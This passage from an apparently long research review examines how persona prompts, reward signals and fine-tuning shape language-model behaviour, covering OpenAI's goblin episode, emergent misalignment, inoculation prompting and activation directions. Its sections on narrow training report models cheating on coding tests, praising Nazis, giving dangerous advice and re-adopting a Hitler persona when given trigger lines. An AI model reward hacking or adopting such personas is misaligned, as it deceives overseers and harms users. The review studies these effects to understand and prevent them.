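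Each effect is measured as a change in log odds. The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In an invented example, a model chooses the clean-up with probability 0.50 when the speaker is shy and 0.80 when the speaker is sociable. The odds rise from 1 to 4, so the log odds rise from 0 to about 1.39, which is the effect of sociability on this question. A rise from 0.95 to about 0.987 also multiplies the odds by four, so it counts as an equally large effect. The measure can therefore show an attribute's influence even when the model was already almost certain of its answer.

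The effects generally kept their direction after post-training, as the training-data explanation predicts. Zhou and colleagues' predictions for new questions also support this explanation. When they multiplied all of a base model's effects by a single number, the results accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of the effects in its post-trained version, measured by squared size. When they used another post-trained model's effects instead, the median was 47 per cent. A post-trained model's response to a description therefore seems to depend more on its own base model than on what post-trained models have in common. The one clear exception was that Tülu's effects predicted those in Llama 3.1 better than Llama's own base model did, but those two assistants share a base model.

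*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that activation directions for traits form early in pre-training and can still change the finished assistant's behaviour. But what a model learns in pre-training may not show until later, so a weak effect in a base model doesn't prove that pre-training taught it little. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material to the pre-training text to give the future assistant particular values. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of those values, against 49.3 for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

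The size of the effects is harder to explain. After post-training, their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's. If post-training only gave the Assistant more weight, framing effects should shrink. In the worked example, raising the Assistant's starting weight from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the line's effect from about 2.2 to 1.65 in log odds. In OLMo-3, however, training on example dialogues strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type. Such training may teach a model to treat a description as an instruction, which the formula doesn't account for. Post-trained models may also give more extreme probabilities in general, which would enlarge every effect in log odds without changing any association.

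In the same OLMo-3 model, however, the effect of gender shrank after post-training in all three types of question. This may be because developers often try to stop models from treating men and women differently, but the study did not test causes.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether these uneven changes followed a pattern by fitting a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and question type. In six of the seven pairs, these multipliers predicted answers to new questions better than a single multiplier did, but the improvement was statistically reliable only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, it removed only 8 per cent of the remaining squared error. Patterns borrowed from another pair, after an adjustment for overall strength, predicted less well than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. Each developer's post-training apparently alters particular associations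 in its own way, on top of a structure that the base model already had.

The study is a limited test of framing instructions because none of its statements concerned a manner of speaking. Some questions were also closely related to the attribute, so not all of the effects were spillover. In addition, multiplying a base model's effects can't account for effects that appear only after post-training. Such effects could make up some of the 21 to 38 per cent that a single multiplier failed to predict.

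### The same person in different words

The fitted patterns transferred less well to a reworded prompt. The original prompt described the speaker and asked "Which option would you choose?" Zhou and colleagues rewrote it as a third-person profile of a survey respondent and asked for the respondent's selection. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the original wording predicted the new answers less well than refitted ones. In OLMo-3, Tülu and Llama 3.1, the old multipliers did worse than a single number for all attributes. Changing only the sample questions and answers in the prompt often did little harm.

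The old and new patterns had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mainly because post-training had strengthened most effects under both wordings. With this shared increase removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

This is a problem for any account in which the model infers a stable character. In the mixture formula, a framing line can affect answers only by changing the characters' weights. Two lines that describe the same person should therefore produce the same weights and the same answers, even if one line says "he" and the other says "you".

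A defender of the theory can reply that the wording is also evidence about the speaker. Phrases such as "profile of the respondent" occur in survey reports, while "you accept moderate risk" might come from a personality quiz or a horoscope, and different people write these. Marks and colleagues also say that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona across contexts. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less informative, because any difference between two wordings can now be explained after the fact. Testing the theory would require finding out who tends to use each phrase, which is possible for OLMo-3 because its developer publishes the training text. If the same kinds of people used two phrases that still produced different answers, inference about the speaker could not be the whole explanation.

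Another result is easier to reconcile with the formula. When Zhou and colleagues put a trait or value into a full profile of a person, its effect on base models was only 2 to 10 per cent of its effect alone. Once a long profile has almost established who is speaking, one more clue should make little difference. But a single sentence may also have little effect in a long prompt for reasons unrelated to character, and the study could not separate these two explanations.

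### Text by a group and text about it

The formula doesn't settle whether a label draws on what a group writes or on stereotypes in what others write about it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) argues that an explicit label, such as "the Asian person", is more strongly associated with text about a group than with text by its members. The study compared four models' answers under such labels with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating those members. On one set of questions, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in most of the 24 comparisons for each of three groups: 23 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people may be because people in a majority seldom mention their race when they write about themselves.

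Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether a less blatant cue helps. They had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. The prompts indicated the group with either a label ("a Hispanic woman") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), and were phrased as a direct statement, in the third person or as a short interview. They counted the words a model used significantly more for one group than for White or male personas. These included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women and "resilience" for Black men and women.

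Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. With either one, the models also almost never switched language. When a direct statement labelled the persona Hispanic, Gemma 3 27B wrote 36.5 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. It never did so when the prompt used a surname instead of the label, or when the same label came up in an interview.

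The interview result is more informative than the name result because the interview still states the group label. Someone who tells an interviewer "My race is Black" is speaking as a member of the group, so similar passages in the training text are more likely to be by members. The training-data explanation would therefore predict the interview result, though Lutz and colleagues did not examine the training text. Names may work simply because they give the model less information about the group. For instance, some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France. A vaguer persona would have fewer stereotypes without being any more accurate. The survey results fit this reading. For OLMo-2 7B, the model that came closest to real opinions, the average distance from each group's actual answers was 0.14 with either a direct label or a name, and 0.12 when the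 label came in an interview. Random answers scored 0.25.

Post-training did not create most of these distortions. Zhou and colleagues separately tested whether models could tell which of two groups of Americans was more likely to give a particular survey answer. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Post-trained models were right 57 to 70 per cent of the time, and base models did about as well, at 54 to 70 per cent. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95 per cent of the time.

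Language offers another way to compare a label with a group's own writing, since Koreans write most Korean text. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026) took 600 requests for personal advice from an English-language forum, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. Eight models answered the requests in English as "a native Korean speaker" or a speaker of one of 11 other languages. The models also answered translated requests in each language, and the researchers translated those answers into English.

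In a separate task, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach. They chose confrontation in 34.1 per cent of cases in plain English, 32.3 per cent with the native-speaker label and 28.8 per cent in the language itself. The label moved the models in the same direction as the language but only about a third as far, whereas a caricature would have moved them further than the language did. The languages in which the models were more confrontational also tended to be those whose labels made them more confrontational, so the label seems to evoke the same associations more weakly. In open-ended answers, the models with the label used more words about friendship and support but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less practical help.

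According to the study, neither set of answers is evidence of how real speakers would respond. Even the answers in Korean came from an assistant whose post-training may have relied heavily on English. The phrase "native Korean speaker" may also suggest someone answering grammar questions on a language forum more than a typical Korean giving advice to a friend.

"You tell it like it is" is also a label, and people probably say it about others more often than blunt people say it about themselves. Descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although that training included no examples of it doing so.

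A researcher could separate the two sources by comparing two prompts. One would contain the line "You tell it like it is", and the other would contain several blunt answers about plumbing or cooking, with no description of the speaker. If hostility to the press comes from what blunt people write, both prompts should produce it. If it comes from what others write about blunt people, the first prompt should produce much more of it than the second.

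## OpenAI's Nerdy personality and framing lines used in training

Post-training can cause a framing instruction to have effects that nobody could predict from its wording or from ordinary text. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains how training for one optional ChatGPT personality led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers.

### Goblins in ordinary answers

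When a user chose the "Nerdy" personality, the model received a short system prompt that described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The prompt included instructions to show enthusiasm about science and critical thinking and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

The first sign came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which may have been tiny, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

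The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and most of it was in responses that used the Nerdy personality. These made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This alone doesn't show that OpenAI's prompt or training was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

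In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI next compared the scores of answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so users' interests could not affect the comparison. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing either word higher. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, but the training would still have made the creatures more common.

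The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblin mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The rates themselves could still differ. For example, if the rate went from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it, both would have quadrupled.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as training examples, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much directly from reinforcement learning.

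OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added a line to the system prompt for its coding tool, Codex. The line, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

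### What the prompt did and what the reward did

The prompt encouraged a playful style, and goblins suit it. Many people associate nerds with fantasy games, so mentioning a goblin can suggest nerdiness, much as dropping a consonant can suggest a social class. Puns or *Star Trek* quotations would have suited a playful mentor equally well, but the reward signal made creature references a habit. OpenAI doesn't explain why the signal favoured creatures, though their association with nerds may have influenced the model, the signal or both.

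GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once OpenAI retired Nerdy, so the Nerdy prompt had still been causing many of the mentions. The increase in GPT-5.5 shows that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each training run used one behaviour and one of 15 system prompts, giving 120 trained models. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other prompts, while those trained under some more unusual prompts mostly did so only under the prompt used in training. Across the four behaviours, the further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default state before training, the more the learned behaviour was limited to that prompt. The correlation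 averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to mention goblins under the playful prompt. The gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and others was 51.3 points, compared with 61.9 without the first step. Matching the playful prompt to other personas reduced the gap by less. This suggests that Nerdy's goblins may have spread because a playful "AI mentor" is quite close to ChatGPT's usual character. However, nobody has published a measurement of how close they are, and Zhao and colleagues trained on ready-made examples instead of using a reward.

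The spread is hard to describe as audience design. Bell's newsreaders changed their pronunciation as they moved back and forth between stations, but ChatGPT mentioned goblins to people who had not chosen Nerdy and had given no sign of wanting whimsy. Mentions also rose in step during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. One could argue that the model was addressing Codex users as fellow nerds, since they are programmers and OpenAI itself jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy", but that wouldn't explain the parallel rise. A closer human comparison is someone who picks up a catchphrase at work and starts using it at home.

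### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Values, like verbal tics, can spread beyond the tasks a model was trained on. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave more generally. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original study, which some of the same researchers had worked on. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the questions resembled coding tasks.

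Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none after training it to express popular ones.

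The original study also included a version in which users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model trained on this version learned from the same code but showed almost no broad misbehaviour on the standard questions, so the request had changed what it learned from the code.

### A line that limits the spread

Inoculation prompting applies this idea deliberately. The developer adds a line to the training examples that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that line out when people use the model. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

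They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the line substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a line that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a very similar line that didn't mention them failed.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the line works by making the examples less surprising. Training adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable. If the line already makes bad code probable, training should change the model's general behavior less.

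Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who independently developed the same method in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this. Lines that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth fits less well because none of the lines made an untuned Qwen model cheat on coding tests, yet training with them still reduced its cheating. Wording also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against flattery much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

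These experiments used ready-made examples, but Anthropic reported that inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on unrelated tests, including one that offered a chance to frame a colleague. Models trained with a line saying that cheating was acceptable in this case still cheated, but they scored about the same on the unrelated tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

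Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute had less success in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat reliably but became misaligned only on some tests. When a reader pointed out that a line asking the model to cheat had produced the most misalignment on average, the researchers replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

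### Behaviour that returns with a prompt

Inoculated models can often still produce the behaviour they were inoculated against. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues trained models on five kinds of bad advice. *Countdown-Code* (2026) covers cheating in reinforcement learning, and Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. In each case, the behaviour was rare without the framing line used in training and common with it.

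| Study | Line used in training | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 1.2% of answers misaligned | 48.1% |
| *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models | "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly" | Almost no cheating | Nearly 100% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | Almost never claims to be Hitler | Nearly 100% |

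Some of this is obedience, since the line asks for malice, so harmless lines are better evidence. Dubiński and colleagues used the "malicious, evil assistant" line to inoculate GPT-4.1 against insecure code, then tested it with other system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. Misalignment was especially high with a prompt that combined two of the lines xAI had blamed for Grok's abusive output, including "You tell it like it is".

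The same prompts did not make ordinary GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code misaligned. This shows that the wording blamed for the Grok incident can be harmless in one model and harmful in another with a different training history. It doesn't show that Grok had such a history, and the test questions were not part of an angry thread on X.

### Why a response is more than inference from old text

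After further training, the Nerdy prompt and "You tell it like it is" both produced behaviour that they had produced much less, or not at all, before. This suggests that a model's response to a framing line is not purely an inference from pre-training text. A reward had greatly strengthened the model's association between nerdiness and goblins, so someone who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that nerdy writers constantly mention goblins.

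Persona selection is consistent with part of this. An Assistant that mentions goblins under one prompt is probably the kind that mentions them under others, and one that writes bad code on request need not be malicious. Both readings are plausible, but they make the response depend on what the developer rewarded as well as on what people wrote.

Other results are hard to explain if the model infers a sensible character from the meaning of a line. In the Hitler experiment, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some models, although it means the opposite of the training line. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant lines sometimes suppressed a trait too. In a test with bad medical advice, a line about a chess player partly reduced broad misalignment. Rewording the inoculation line from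 example to example often removed much of its benefit. So some of the apparent protection comes from tying behaviour to a fixed piece of text, whatever it says. However, they ran each condition only once, and in the Spanish and capitals test irrelevant lines strengthened the traits.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the text with a small add-on trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it while the model learned its main task, then discarded it. The simplest version strongly suppressed the trait and left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did, though it also weakened some of the behaviour they wanted to keep. Training can therefore get much of the benefit without any text explaining why the model is misbehaving.

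By contrast, Jose and Stastny gave models an explanation but no line in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The models then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Their misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation line. Similar documents did work when they linked cheating to new ethical views, so Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add an association more easily than override an old one.

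The association between cheating and bad character probably comes from pre-training, as does much of what makes a framing line about malice more effective than one about writing code. Comparing a base model with its finished version cannot show which stage of post-training changed the response to a line, so a researcher would need versions saved between the stages. They would also need to know which lines the developer used in training, which companies rarely publish.

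## What changes inside the network

If the mechanistic explanation is right, a framing instruction has side effects because the directions that track different traits overlap in the network's activations. Researchers can test this on open models by recording the activations and altering them.

### Finding and testing a direction

At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers. Anthropic's study of persona vectors set out a way to find a pattern in this list that tracks a trait, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows it with small changes. To find a direction for malice, researchers give a model two opposite prompts, one that calls for malice and one for harmlessness, and ask the same questions under both. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A malicious answer is to keep the money and return the empty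 wallet. A judge model scores each answer for malice and coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit. They then average the activations over the remaining answers on each side and subtract:

direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

If the averages were (2, 5, 1) with malice and (1, 5, 3) without it, the direction would be (1, 0, −2). The second number is zero because malice doesn't change the second average. Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as their topics, but it keeps every difference, so if the malicious answers are also ruder or shorter, the direction will reflect that too.

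A difference in activations doesn't show that the network uses that difference, so researchers next test this by steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answers neutral questions, and check whether the judge finds more of the trait. They also steer with random directions, because any large enough disturbance might change the answers.

Researchers can also use a direction to measure a trait in a prompt's activations. They multiply the activations by the direction, number by number, add up the results and divide by the direction's length to get a reading. In Anthropic's tests of system prompts, this kind of reading rose before the answer began. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) measured how closely the reading follows the prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. For each trait, another model wrote 25 system prompts that called for it at levels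 from 1 to 5. The level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the reading for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57 per cent for flattery and encouragement, and 34 per cent for hallucination.

These figures measure how well the activations reflect what the prompt asks for, not how much of the trait appears in the answers. They are probably a little too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that fitted these same prompts best. Each prompt also named the trait they measured, so the figures are not evidence about spillover. Shorter prompts produced stronger readings than longer ones with the same meaning, a side observation that matters for framing lines.

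### Overlapping traits

The cosine between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that, among the Big Five personality traits used in psychology, extraversion had a cosine of 0.68 with openness, 0.25 with agreeableness, 0.04 with conscientiousness and −0.46 with neuroticism. If a prompt pushes the activations 10 units along the extraversion direction, they also move 6.8 units towards openness and 4.6 away from neuroticism, while conscientiousness hardly changes. Asking for an outgoing assistant might therefore also make it more curious and less anxious.

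If overlap between trait directions causes these side effects, removing the overlap should remove them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two small models up and down each of five personality traits and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, steering for openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. After they made the five directions perpendicular to one another, openness still changed by 2.9 points and neuroticism by 3.0.

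Bhandari and colleagues conclude that separating the directions does not separate the behaviours. Their test is less decisive than it looks because it leaves some of the original overlap in place. The method makes the new directions perpendicular to one another but not to the old ones, so if two traits start with a cosine of 0.68, the adjusted direction for one still has a cosine of about 0.37 with the original direction for the other.

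However, the side effect shrank by only about a seventh, so overlap at the point of steering is unlikely to be the whole cause. Later layers could combine the traits again. The judge could also contribute by rating a very curious answer as calm, even if nothing in it concerns anxiety.

The amount of overlap also varies between studies. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They then used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait's score, and the five directions were nearly perpendicular. Either the different model or the different method could explain this. Regression fits one trait's score, while a contrast between high and low examples can also pick up traits that usually accompany it. A cosine of 0.68 therefore applies to a particular model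 and method of measurement, and may not describe how the network itself separates traits.

These directions were good at detecting traits but poor at producing them. Steering along them changed which ready-made statements the model chose to describe itself, but it had little effect on open-ended answers, and extra text in the prompt easily overrode it. A prompt apparently does more than push the activations along one of these five directions.

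Some traits can also be shifted further than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, towards 53 traits and scored the results out of 100. Traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, rose by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss, while general traits of style and temperament rose by 21.4 and 11.3 points. The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models rarely showed by default.

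Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by more than five points. Zeng and colleagues also steered only to increase traits. Their results suggest that a framing line could easily bring out exaggeration or flattery, but they don't show that a model's default traits are hard to weaken. The accuracy prompts that made several assistants less sympathetic weakened a default trait, and this experiment could not have detected that kind of change.

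Of 19 general traits, 16 were easy to increase in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss, where more traits were already strong or resistant to steering. So the same framing instruction could have wider effects in one assistant than in another, even if both had learned similar associations from text.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated how many independent ways a model has of being a different character, which comparing traits two at a time doesn't show. They compiled 275 roles, from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hives, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each role under each of five system prompts. One question asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work. After discarding answers that didn't show the role, they averaged the activations for each role.

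They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The Assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this component but nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of the other roles to the default Assistant and closely matches the first component.

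With so few dimensions, one instruction is likely to change many traits. A 19-dimensional space can hold at most 19 mutually perpendicular directions, so hundreds of traits can't all vary independently within it. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and again found a space with few dimensions. Traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious were at one end of its main component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. A request for flippancy that moves the activations along this component should also make the model less conscientious.

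Bluntness may be linked to different traits in different models. Qwen's third component seemed to run from empathetic to blunt, with counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. If "You tell it like it is" moved Qwen towards the blunt end, the model might also sound like someone who breaks rules. But Lu and colleagues chose this label by looking at the roles, and they put a question mark after it. Llama and Gemma also had different third components.

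The method also partly explains the low number of dimensions. Averaging up to 1,200 answers to the same questions removes most of the variation in subject matter. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of roles, and a list of familiar types may vary in fewer ways than real speakers do. In a sample of 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, the components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly concerns content and grammar, but it could also include opinions on particular subjects, such as whether a newspaper is honest.

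Steering a model along the axis can change the identity it claims as well as its style. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, though nobody had asked them for mysticism.

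However, a character's position on the axis does not determine its values. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. This fits Berczi and colleagues' finding that a model can deeply adopt an identity with little change in its values.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt for the model under test. The tested model stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. So a framing line is only one influence on the model's position, and a run of technical questions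 may move the model back towards the Assistant while the line is still in place.

The axis seems to predate post-training, but one piece of evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components when they ran the analysis on Gemma's base model. However, they recorded the base model's activations as it read text that the post-trained model had written, rather than asking it to play the roles itself. The result shows that the base model distinguishes between such texts, which it might do by vocabulary alone.

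A second experiment used the axis from post-trained models to steer two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis was therefore already somewhat associated with helpful people before post-training, as the training-data explanation would predict.

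### A direction for preferences

Roles and traits mostly describe how a model behaves. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that tracks what a model favours, which is closer to evaluative commitment. The researchers offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and recorded which one the model chose.

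They turned these choices into a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the task wins. The statistical model treats a task's appeal as varying from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ:

P(task i beats task j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time. If one task's utility exceeds the other's by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, it is chosen about 84 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

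Gilg and colleagues then built a probe, a formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the request. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is called the preference vector. The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks and tested them on others. The predictions correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics the probe had not seen, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

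A probe could do this well by recognising a task's subject without tracking the model's preference for the task. To distinguish these possibilities, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and added a compliant answer after each request. They then recorded the probe's scores with no persona and under an "evil" prompt, which describes a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. As a control, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

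| Probe trained on | No persona | "Evil" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe reversed but the encoder's did not, so the text alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. However, the encoder's score moved considerably towards zero, and it reversed in another test when the prompt told the model to lie. The content of the prompt may therefore explain part of the change in Gemma. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the "evil" prompt but did not reverse.

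The prompt spells out a taste for harm, so the change in preference is not spillover. A direction learned from the Assistant's choices also tracked the choices of a character with very different tastes, which is more informative. Gilg and colleagues tested this with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the probe trained on the Assistant's choices predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That is weak, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's tastes should have scored below zero. The probe also predicted the utilities of each of the other five personas better than the Assistant's own utilities did.

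Steering gave stronger results in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Across the personas, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5 per cent with the strongest negative steering to about 95 per cent with the strongest positive steering. In open-ended answers, steering with the same vector made the evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. The vector seems to represent whatever the current character favours.

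This suggests how a short instruction could change many commitments at once. If it changed the character, the same direction would mark different things as good, without the instruction having to alter the model's view of each subject separately. The experiment doesn't show that a line about manner can do this, because most of the personas had a paragraph describing their tastes.

The sharing has limits. Steering with the vector had no comparable effect on Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes trained on the Assistant and on the sadist could hardly predict the other persona's preferences, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. But a probe trained on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into that model. The two tests differ in model, character and training, so they don't show whether training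 a persona generally creates separate preferences. They suggest a possible reason for the difference Hunter and colleagues found between raising a trait by prompting and by training.

An instruction can also change preferences on a single subject. Gilg and colleagues added lines such as "You adore cheese" and compared the change in the probe's scores with the change in the model's choices. The two correlated at about 0.95 for tasks about the named subject and at 0.86 for tasks that mixed subjects, such as a maths problem about cheese. They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example so that the person found talks on AI fascinating instead of dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons in Gemma, the matching task's score rose the most of the 50 tasks.

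A model told to adore cheese is following instructions when it prefers tasks about cheese, but its activations register even this narrow change. This matters for any explanation based on a few broad dimensions. If a request for bluntness also produces distrust of the press, the reason isn't that the network can only change its whole character at once.

### What the directions leave unexplained

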